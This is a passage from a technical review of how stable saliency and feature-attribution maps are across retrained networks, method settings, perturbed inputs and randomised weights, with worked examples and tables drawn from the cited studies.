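Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and the measure probably overstates its stability. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so even unrelated maps average to a positive value. If every cell of a map were a random number between 0 and 1, the ratio would be about 1.7. Woerl and colleagues did also see less variation when they compared last-layer Grad-CAM maps by eye, but some networks' maps still differed enough to suggest inconsistent interpretations.

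SHAP's low score is not necessarily a defect. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method may show the effects of initialisation more clearly because it is very specific to the features a network exploits.

### Credit applicants and missing examples

Black and colleagues, who proved that classifiers can assign identical labels but have unrelated gradients, also measured how gradients vary in ordinary training. They used seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine, and trained 500 networks for each tabular dataset and 200 for each image dataset. Some networks differed only in their random seed, and others only in one example left out of the training data. For tabular data, they compared input gradients for all 276 pairs of 24 randomly chosen networks.

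Each number below is the average fraction of the top five features that two explanations share. The first column is a baseline that compares explanations for different inputs to the same network.

| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different seed | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
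| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, two networks with different seeds shared fewer than two of their top five features (an overlap of 0.27). Some features counted for a decision in one network and against it in another. Retraining with one applicant left out changed about half of the top five. On Seizure, a set of brain recordings, two networks' explanations of the same recording were no more similar than one network's explanations of two different recordings.

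The amount of data probably explains some of the difference in overlap between datasets. German Credit has only 1,000 applicants and the network has about 17,000 weights, so many different functions fit the data. Adult, a census dataset, has about 15,000 training examples and a much higher overlap. But Seizure has nearly 8,000 training examples and the lowest overlap. Its 178 features are successive readings from one recording, and neighbouring readings are likely to be similar. If two networks rely on adjacent readings, a top-five comparison shows no overlap between them.

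The German Credit networks also differed in their decisions. For 57% of test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks gave different labels, compared with 9% on Adult. Some of the variation in their gradients therefore accompanies differences in behaviour.

Explanations that don't use derivatives also vary between seeds. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and found that, on average, 40% to 60% of the most important units of an explanation differed between seeds. The patterns were similar for input gradients, attention weights (which the networks compute to set how much each word counts) and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses around one input. LIME doesn't use the network's gradients, so at least part of the variation must come from the networks.

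### Two biology studies with opposite results

Two preprints from 2026 report nearly opposite results. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, Victor (2026) tried to tell heat-stressed coral from unstressed coral using 13 samples with 90,579 molecular measurements each. In vertical federated learning, several laboratories hold different measurements of the same samples and train a joint model without sharing the raw data. Victor simulated four laboratories. Each had a small network that condensed its measurements into 64 numbers, and a central network combined the numbers from all four into a prediction. After 20 training steps, each laboratory scored its measurements by the absolute derivatives of its 64 numbers and kept the highest-scoring ones.

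Victor compared the selections with an index that is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical choices. With the same training samples and different seeds, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06. With the same seed and different training samples, it was between 0.13 and 0.30. The choice of measurements depended more on the random starting weights than on which coral samples were used for training. A t-test, which compares the average values of stressed and unstressed samples without using a network, selected identical measurements whatever the seed. The gradients also did not select more useful measurements. When each laboratory kept the same number of measurements, the classifier ranked a stressed sample above an unstressed one about 93% of the time with gradient selection and 94% with random selection, a difference far too small to detect with 13 samples. Victor has withdrawn the conclusions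 of three earlier versions, including a ranking of the types of measurement by their gradients. Because of a bug, those versions also evaluated the competing methods at arbitrary points in training.

In *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement. They studied models that predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, will bind to a peptide, a short protein fragment that may come from a virus. They trained each model with three seeds and tracked its attributions throughout training. The attributions highlighted similar parts of the molecules in each run, both for NetTCR-2.2, a convolutional network explained with Grad-CAM, and for TULIP, a transformer explained with an attention-based method.

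This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. Li and colleagues compared the seeds visually and gave no measure of agreement. They also compared groups of positions rather than individual ones. They grouped positions whose attributions rose and fell together during training, then labelled each group by its members' most common structural roles, such as contact with the receptor. About 75% of peptide positions lie buried in the molecule that presents the peptide to the immune cell, so the label for that role is likely to recur even if the exact positions change. When they applied a different explanation method to the same model, they sometimes got a different explanation, so agreement between seeds doesn't establish which method is right.

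Several differences could explain the opposite results. The coral networks had taken 20 small training steps and had barely moved from their random starting weights, whereas NetTCR-2.2 trained for 200 passes through its data and TULIP for 300. The coral gradients may have accurately described networks that had learned very little. The coral gradients were also derivatives of intermediate numbers, so a measurement could get a high score without affecting the prediction.

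How well explanations agree across retrained networks probably also depends on the unit of comparison. Retraining a linear model on duplicated features can change the weight on each copy while leaving their total the same. Comparing groups of positions can similarly hide differences within a group, and Grad-CAM's coarse cells may hide differences between pixels. If so, a finding that the network relies on the sky should hold after retraining more often than a finding that it relies on 50 particular pixels. Scoring the same set of networks both by position and by group would test this.

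### Averaging over networks

The most direct way to reduce seed noise is to average the maps of many retrained networks. If the noise is independent across networks, the noise in the average falls as 1/√n, so averaging 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, this would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. Architectures that start at 0.44 would need 47 networks to reach 3. This is affordable for small classifiers but not for a model that costs millions to train.

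Black and colleagues combine averaging with voting. In their selective ensembles, each network votes for a label, and a statistical test checks whether the most popular label's lead could be due to chance. If it could, the ensemble abstains. With a 5% threshold and ten networks, at least nine must agree in a two-way contest. Five networks are too few, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. Ensembles of ten never predicted conflicting labels for the same test input. They abstained on 3% to 6% of inputs for most datasets, but on 29% for German Credit.

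The theorem behind this method limits the probability of returning a label other than the one that most retrained networks would choose, but it guarantees nothing about maps. To produce a map, Black and colleagues average the members' input gradients for the ensemble's chosen label, and they report that this roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. An organisation that deploys the whole ensemble can reasonably use this average to explain it, but the average doesn't explain any single member.

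Madhyastha and Jain average weights instead of maps. Their method updates a running average of the network's weights after every batch of training examples and restarts training from that average after each pass through the data. This reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average and made gradient explanations more consistent. Accuracy mostly held steady or rose, although for one convolutional network on medical notes it fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. The method produces a single network, so the resulting map describes a model that someone could deploy, but only if they had trained it this way from the start.

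### Smoothing and robust training

SmoothGrad can make a map steadier without any retraining. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, analysed what the added stability costs. Their measure of instability is the most that replacing one training example can change a map's expected distance from the average map over possible training sets. For SmoothGrad with noise level σ, they prove an upper bound proportional to

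1 / σ^q

where q lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as training takes larger steps or the training loss becomes less smooth. They also prove that the distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient, which they call the fidelity error, is at most a constant times σ. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the bound on the fidelity error. If q is 0.1, it lowers the bound on instability by only 7%. Since both are upper bounds, real maps may follow neither curve closely.

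In the one-variable example where the function is flat beyond x = 1, SmoothGrad approaches 0.5 at every x as σ grows. At that limit it is perfectly steady but no longer shows where the function is flat. A departure from the raw gradient can still be informative. At x = 2 the raw gradient is zero, and SmoothGrad's value of 0.16 shows that x matters, even though Ye and Farnia's definition counts it as an error.

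Ye and Farnia illustrate the trade-off with two networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two networks' smoothed maps of a test image were more alike than their raw maps, but less faithful to the raw gradients. Woerl and colleagues found that adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients raised the signal-to-noise ratio for all three architectures on one dataset, CIFAR-10, but for none on Imagenette. They computed the smoothed results on only 50 images per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

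Another approach changes the network so that its gradients vary less. In adversarial training, each step searches for a small change to the training images that increases the network's error as much as possible, then trains on the altered images. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined this with a blur inside the network. They motivate their method with a bound for a one-layer model, where the gradient changes by at most the product of the activation function's curvature, the squared size of the weights and the change in the input. Both this bound and the earlier one from Dombrowski and colleagues trace instability to sharp bends.

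Adversarial training concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels and made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to the input. But it worsened a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the network's output. For input gradients on Fashion-MNIST, this measure (lower is better) rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and the internal blur brought it down to 11.77. On all three datasets, for both input gradients and Integrated Gradients, the blur improved the measure but left it worse than for an ordinary network.

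Accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur added. The stability measurements also cover only changes to the input, so they don't show whether networks trained this way with different seeds would produce similar maps. A more basic problem for debugging is that a map of the robust network doesn't explain the mistakes of the ordinary network it replaced.

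### Explaining one network or a way of training

For a fixed network, class and input, there is only one input gradient, so a different map from a retrained network doesn't show that the original map was wrong, but it does undermine the claim that the map reveals something about the data or about what this way of training usually produces.

Woerl and colleagues mainly wanted to learn about the data. Their motivating example is a classifier that uses tissue images to predict how a tumour will develop. Researchers might use it to learn which visual features matter, but a region that only one network in 30 highlights is weak evidence for that purpose. Someone debugging a deployed classifier, however, needs to know what that particular network does, even if it is unusual. Ye and Farnia make the same distinction and conclude that debugging requires fidelity, while scientific discovery requires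 stability.

In the earlier example of a lesion and a hospital's tag, suppose that nine of ten networks rely entirely on the lesion, but the hospital deploys the tenth, which relies entirely on the tag. The average map gives the lesion 0.9 and the tag 0.1. This is a good summary of what the training procedure usually produces, but it is badly wrong about the deployed network.

The other nine maps are still useful to the engineer because they suggest that the reliance on the tag was an accident of one training run, so choosing a different network might avoid it. If all ten networks relied on the tag, another seed would be unlikely to help, and the engineer would need to change the training data. The same reasoning applies to influence functions, whose estimates also vary between training runs.

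But differences between the networks don't justify every unstable map. Neither the ratios of Woerl and colleagues nor the overlaps of Black and colleagues distinguish differences in what the networks rely on from differences in slope that affect no decision. An engineer can check which kind it is by erasing the tag and running all ten networks again. If only the deployed network's score falls, its unusual map reflected a real fault. If no score changes, the difference between the maps had little to do with reliance on the tag.

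Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the engineer removes the tags from the training data, retrains, and finds that the map no longer highlights the corner where the tag used to be. Retraining on the old data with a new seed might have produced the same change in the map. A fair comparison needs several networks trained with the repair and several without it, and a test of how each responds when a tag appears.

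## Experiments that change the method's settings or the input slightly

A retrained network may produce a different saliency map because the network itself has changed. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the network fixed while they change the explanation method's settings or slightly alter the input.

### Sample counts, noise levels and seeds

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used two standard image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and adversarially trained, or "robust", versions of both. For SmoothGrad, they compared the map made from the default 50 noisy copies of a photograph with maps made from 100 to 800 copies.

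They also varied the random seed of LIME and of Meaningful Perturbation, a method that uses gradient descent to find a small region whose blurring removes the evidence for a class. The numbers are average SSIM values, where 1 means that the setting made no difference:

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
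| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| LIME, seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The study didn't vary SmoothGrad's own seed, but the first row gives some idea of the effect. The sampling error in an average falls as 1/√n, so a map from 800 copies has about a quarter of the error of a map from 50. Much of the difference between them is probably error in the 50-copy map, and two 50-copy maps with different seeds should differ even more. This conflicts with Smilkov and colleagues' advice that more than 50 copies bring little improvement, but they judged the maps by eye, and Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps could look stable while their pixel values changed. Simply using more copies reduces this kind of instability.

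Averaging more noisy copies doesn't make SmoothGrad less sensitive to the noise level σ, because σ determines how large a neighbourhood the method averages over. Maps with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 cover different neighbourhoods, and neither is more correct. When Bansal and colleagues compared both with a map at σ = 0.2, the average rank correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary network's was at most 0.4. A highlighted region that disappears at a slightly different σ is weak evidence of a bug.

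### Why average scores hid the problem

Studies of explanation methods usually report an accuracy score averaged over a whole dataset, such as localisation error, which measures how badly the highlighted region misses the main object. For a single image, LIME's localisation error on GoogLeNet had a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds. But if the error rises for some images and falls for others, the average barely changes. If the error for each of 1,735 images varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.004.

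The same effect appears in the insertion score, which measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as the highest-ranked pixels are restored to a blank image. When this score was averaged over a dataset, LIME's random seed mattered 130 times less than the number of segments into which LIME divides the image. Such averages are a reasonable basis for choosing between methods, but not for investigating a single misclassified photograph, where the variation doesn't cancel out.

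Adversarial training made the SmoothGrad maps much steadier, but it didn't make them better at locating objects. The average localisation error was 0.27 for the ordinary GoogLeNet and 0.28 for the adversarially trained one, and 0.26 for both versions of ResNet-50. Adversarial training also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50. It didn't consistently make LIME's maps steadier, possibly because it protects against small pixel changes while LIME hides whole segments of the image.

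### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and more computation can't settle which one to use. Suppose a network's score is the brightness of one pixel minus the brightness of its neighbour:

S(x) = x₁ − x₂

In the image to be explained, the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0), so the score is 1. Uniformly black, grey and white images all score 0, which makes each a plausible stand-in for "no signal". But they give different attributions:

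| Baseline | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1 |

The zeros appear because a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution. The model is linear, so saturation and curvature play no part. If the black pixel were a dark lesion on a bright scan, using a black baseline would give the lesion zero attribution. An engineer can't use completeness to choose a baseline, because every row adds up to 1.

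### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test in which the numbers that represent an image change but the image and the prediction don't. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, but its first layer compensates for the shift. If a unit in the first network computes w·x + b, and every input has a constant m added to it, the second network uses the bias b − w·m:

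w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every later unit therefore receives the same numbers as before, and the two networks have identical outputs and input gradients for each digit.

The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test by producing the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on which method it averaged.

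The two-pixel example shows why a baseline of zeros fails. Subtracting 1 from both pixels changes the image from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the second network still gives a score of 1. But zero now represents white instead of black, so all the credit moves from the white pixel to the black one. This is consistent with the earlier point that Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, because the two networks need different numerical inputs to produce the same output and so compute different functions.

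One reply is that the baseline is also an image, so it should shift with the data. If m is added to the baseline as well as to the input, the distance between them stays the same:

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

Every point on the path also moves by m, and the second network has the same gradients at the shifted points as the first had at the original ones, so the attributions can't change. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for a baseline filled with the darkest value in the dataset, which moves from 0 to −1 along with the digits.

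They then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps, even with the darkest-value baseline. That baseline was still a uniform image, whereas the new encoding represents a black picture as the checkerboard itself. Using the checkerboard as the baseline would have restored the original maps. Adjusting the baseline to match the encoding therefore solves the problem for Integrated Gradients, but not for gradient times input, which has no baseline.

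The test still exposes an easy mistake. Engineers often subtract the dataset's average colour from every image before passing it to a network, so an array of zeros represents that average colour. For ImageNet, it is a dull grey of about 0.49 red, 0.46 green and 0.41 blue, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An engineer who supplies zeros and believes the baseline is black will misread the map. Displaying the baseline would reveal the error for images, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that visual checks are difficult or inappropriate for audio and text.

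### Nearly identical inputs

In 2018, two researchers at MIT proposed measuring how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input. For an explanation e(x), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, estimate

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum is over nearby inputs x′, with each feature at most 0.1 away from its original value. A high L(x) means that at least one neighbour has a very different explanation. The ratio depends on the scale of the map, since dividing every attribution by 100 also divides L(x) by 100, so comparisons between methods need some care.

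Adding random noise to a handwritten digit barely changed the predicted probability, but the explanations varied considerably. They varied most for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the model's response. The second experiment was a search near each of 100 digits for the input that most destabilised the explanation. Every method was vulnerable, though gradient-based methods were less so than those that repeatedly alter the input.

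For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost indistinguishable image with a very different input-gradient map. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the search on only a few photographs because it took a lot of computation. The example therefore doesn't show how common such pairs are.

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for similar worst-case changes to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found them for every method they attacked, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In an example described in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the attributions for a monarch butterfly moved from its wings to green leaves in the background. An engineer could easily mistake that map for evidence of a spurious signal. The curvature of the network's score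 surface makes such shifts possible.

### How much worse is the worst case?

Random noise can also scramble raw gradients. Bansal and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their photographs and compared the gradient maps with those of the original photographs. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks was at most about 0.03. The noise therefore destroyed almost all of the ordering of individual pixels in their maps, even though it wasn't chosen to do so. However, Bansal and colleagues describe this as a large amount of noise, so two good photographs of the same scene might give much more similar maps. Rank correlation also can't show whether the same broad region remained highlighted.

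Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured how much random noise and deliberate attacks change attribution maps on six ImageNet networks. They allowed each input value to change by at most 0.1, then recorded the largest change in the map among 50 random perturbations and the largest change that an attack could produce without altering the predicted class. For Integrated Gradients, the attack changed the map about two to four times as much as the random noise did. The random figure is the largest of 50 attempts, so the gap between the attack and a typical perturbation is wider. Noise alone still changed the maps substantially, so engineers can encounter this problem even without an attacker.

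Some instability in a map may be desirable, though. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a network that uses both the object and some background noise, where the noise matters more for some inputs than for others. They suggest that a map for debugging should probably include the noise, because the engineer wants to trace everything that influenced the output. By this standard, a debugging map should be as steady as the network's own behaviour, and a steadier one may omit something that influenced the output.

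### Smoother maps of different networks

Methods that clean up noisy maps can also hide differences between networks. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies in SmoothGrad, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 grew more similar to the raw gradients of the robust ResNet-50, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. With Guided Backpropagation, the similarity rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Someone comparing these maps might conclude that the two networks behave alike, although the ordinary one is far more sensitive to small pixel changes. The evidence would be stronger if the study had smoothed both networks' maps, since SSIM may rise simply because one map has less speckle.

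Several later methods build on Integrated Gradients and try to reduce the noise that accumulates along its path. Guided Integrated Gradients (2021) steers the path away from points with large gradients. Important Direction Gradient Integration, or IDGI (2023), keeps the original path but divides each step's change in score among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Myana and colleagues' method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), modifies how IDGI divides this change.

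### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

At each point on the path, ERIG computes the gradient gᵢ for every feature and turns the squared gradients into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The method multiplies each weight by the change in the network's score over that step, then adds the results along the path. The attributions therefore satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the total change in the score. Raising the temperature τ spreads the credit more evenly, from mostly the features with the steepest slopes when τ is small to nearly equal weights when τ is large.

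Myana and colleagues prove that when the input changes slightly, the change in the map has two parts. One comes from the score moving differently along the new path, and its upper bound doesn't depend on τ. The other comes from changes in the weights, and its upper bound is proportional to 1/τ. The constants in these bounds generally can't be calculated for deep networks, so the researchers chose τ by experiment and found that 3 worked well across several models.

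For the two-pixel contrast model, ERIG gives each pixel 0.5 whether the baseline is black, grey or white, because the two slopes have the same square and ERIG doesn't multiply by the distance from the baseline. This is consistent with a test of twelve baselines on two networks, in which the main faithfulness scores for the uniform colours stayed within 4% of their average. Random-noise baselines were less predictable. One kind reduced the overlap between the map and the object by three quarters on one network but hardly affected it on the other.

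A serious drawback of the formula is that it gives credit even to features that have no effect. Suppose the score is just x₁ and the network ignores x₂. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing. ERIG with τ = 3 gives x₁ only 0.58 and x₂ the remaining 0.42, because even a gradient of zero produces a positive weight. The ranking is still correct, and rescaling the colours of a heat map can hide this uniform background. But an engineer can't tell from the number itself that a feature had no effect. As τ rises, both attributions approach 0.5, so the map becomes steadier but less informative.

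### Steadier, but more faithful?

The experiments in Myana and colleagues make it possible to compare the gains in stability with the gains in faithfulness. These are the results for ResNet101:

| Method | Absolute change in map | Relative change in map | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
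| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 88 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Both stability columns show the worst result from 50 random perturbations, and lower is better. The relative measure divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the image. Higher insertion scores are better because the model's confidence should rise quickly as the top-ranked pixels are added back, and lower deletion scores are better because confidence should fall quickly as those pixels are removed.

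The absolute measure exaggerates ERIG's stability, making it look over 100 times steadier than its closest rival, IDGI. Weights that add up to 1 across the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image are tiny, so absolute changes in the map are tiny too. Across all six networks, ERIG was 31 to 200 times steadier than the next-best method on the absolute measure, but 1.4 to 13 times steadier on the relative one. The relative range is a fairer estimate and is still a real improvement.

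Which of two methods is steadier can depend on whether steadiness is measured in absolute or relative terms. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad is about five times steadier than Integrated Gradients in absolute terms but more than three times less steady in relative terms. The order also reversed on one other network, though the relative difference there was small. SmoothGrad and Guided Integrated Gradients both had worse deletion scores than ordinary Integrated Gradients on all six networks, so by that test any gain in steadiness did not come with greater faithfulness.

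ERIG's insertion and deletion scores are better than those of Integrated Gradients but close to IDGI's. This suggests that much of the gain comes from squaring the gradients, which ERIG and IDGI both do, while the temperature-controlled weights mainly add stability. The experiments with different temperatures also support this, since raising τ above 3 kept reducing the noise in the maps but made them less faithful. Myana and colleagues warn that less noise and more stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

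A more direct test uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from separate parts. The researchers deleted each part in turn, measured the fall in the network's score, and compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking of the parts in the saliency map. Converted to average rank correlations, the results were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
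| SmoothGrad | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| IDGI | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ERIG | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

ERIG improved on Integrated Gradients only slightly for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, but by a wide margin for ViT-B, a transformer. SmoothGrad did slightly better than ERIG on two of the three networks and much worse on the third. On ResNet-50, ERIG gives a far steadier map than Integrated Gradients, but with a correlation of 0.22, its ranking of the bird's parts is still a poor guide to which ones the network needed.

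## Experiments that randomise the network's weights

Some explanations fail by staying the same after someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues designed tests for this failure in 2018, and researchers were still running them on new explanation methods in 2026.

### Three ways to break a network

In the main test, the researchers randomise the layer that produces the class scores and compute a new map. They then randomise the layer below it as well, and continue down the network until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A second test randomises only one layer, which shows whether a map depends on that layer.

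The third test uses a new network trained on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Training continues until the network has memorised more than 95% of the labels, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a map reflects what a network has learned about the relation between images and labels, this network's maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

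The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed after the upper layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge because their maps still showed the shape of the object, and the measured similarity depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions.

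The original result for Guided Backpropagation was partly wrong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. This casts doubt on the most striking pictures, such as a bone X-ray whose maps from a trained network and a completely random one were almost indistinguishable. But the main finding held when Sixt and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet photographs, as Guided Backpropagation was still insensitive to the later layers. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that it also failed the randomisation test on another 1,000.

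### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where an image's brightness changes sharply, without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. A viewer who expects the network to base the label "dog" on the dog's pixels may take an outline of the dog as confirmation.

A network can outline objects without any training. Consider a single row of pixels and a network with one filter, whose random weights are −0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. At each position, the filter multiplies the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour by these weights, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. The network's score is the sum over all positions. If the brightness drops from 3 to 1, the input gradient around the drop is:

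| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Away from the drop, every filter position is active and the gradient is the sum of the weights, 0.2. At the drop, two positions have negative totals and switch off, so the gradients at neighbouring pixels lose some of the terms in that sum. The gradient therefore marks the edge even though the weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues made the same argument for a two-dimensional network with one convolutional layer. They tentatively suggested that it extends to deeper networks, where the raw gradient looks more like noise.

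### Why the upper layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason why some maps ignore the upper layers. Their main theorem covers methods related to Guided Backpropagation, including a common version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for a class, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this down to the pixels. The common version passes back only positive contributions, so each layer acts on the scores as a matrix without negative entries.

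Multiplying many such matrices together tends to erase differences. Suppose each layer has two units, and passing through a layer backwards gives the first unit 0.7 of its old score plus 0.4 of the second's, while the second gets the rest. An explanation of "cat" starts at (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" at (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
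| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 8 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) |

After eight layers, the two explanations agree to three decimal places. The product of the matrices is now close to rank 1, so it sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction, and only the length varies. Heat maps are usually rescaled before display, which removes the differences in length. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product approaches rank 1 for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

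Negative entries can prevent convergence. If a layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), the two vectors stay at right angles however many times the layer is applied. Ordinary gradients involve negative weights, and they didn't converge in the experiments. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, didn't converge either. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

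As a result, the map barely changes with the class being explained. On a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because standard test images usually contain only one kind of object.

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative signals but still multiplies by negative weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend an earlier explanation of the method's behaviour. They prove that in a random network with one large hidden layer, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

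A network with two pixels and eight hidden units shows why. Each unit's two weights form an arrow, and the eight arrows are evenly spaced around a circle. The input is also an arrow, pointing midway between two of them. Only the four units whose arrows lie within 90° of the input are active. Suppose the upper layers send these four the signals +1, −1, +1 and −1, in order around the circle. The raw gradient adds the arrows with these signs, and the result is at right angles to the input. Guided Backpropagation drops the two negative signals, and the remaining arrows add up to a direction only 22.5° from the input. If randomising the upper layers reverses all four signals, the raw gradient reverses too, but the Guided Backpropagation result turns by only 45°, to 22.5° on the other side of the input. With more units, it would stay even closer to the input, because every active arrow has a component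 in the input's direction and the method never subtracts an arrow.

The theorem describes trained networks less well because their weights don't point evenly in all directions. In Zheng and colleagues' pictures, a trained network's maps lost background details such as leaves but kept the edges of the bird. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights, but mostly those of the lower layers, so its maps do little to help an engineer find out why the network chose one class over another.

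### Dropped signs and black pixels

The first published objection concerned Integrated Gradients. An early version of the 2018 work had reported rank correlations near 1 between the method's maps from trained and randomised networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied that the correlations were high because the comparison ignored the signs of the values and because a black baseline sets every black pixel to zero in both maps. Those pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit.

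With signs kept, the correlation between the two networks' explanations fell to 0. With absolute values but without the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. Sundararajan and Taly attribute the remaining 0.4 to multiplying by the pixel values, which are the same for both networks. When they multiplied the same digits by two sets of random numbers, the absolute values of the products still had a correlation of 0.42.

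This objection is convincing but limited to one method and 50 digits. It shows that the signed attributions depend on the weights. Sundararajan and Taly also concede that part of every unsigned map is simply the image. Many heat maps show only absolute values, so a viewer will see the digit whether or not the network has learned anything. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately. Rescaling also hides the fact that the randomised network's attributions added up to almost nothing, as completeness requires when the score collapses.

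### Does the task decide the result?

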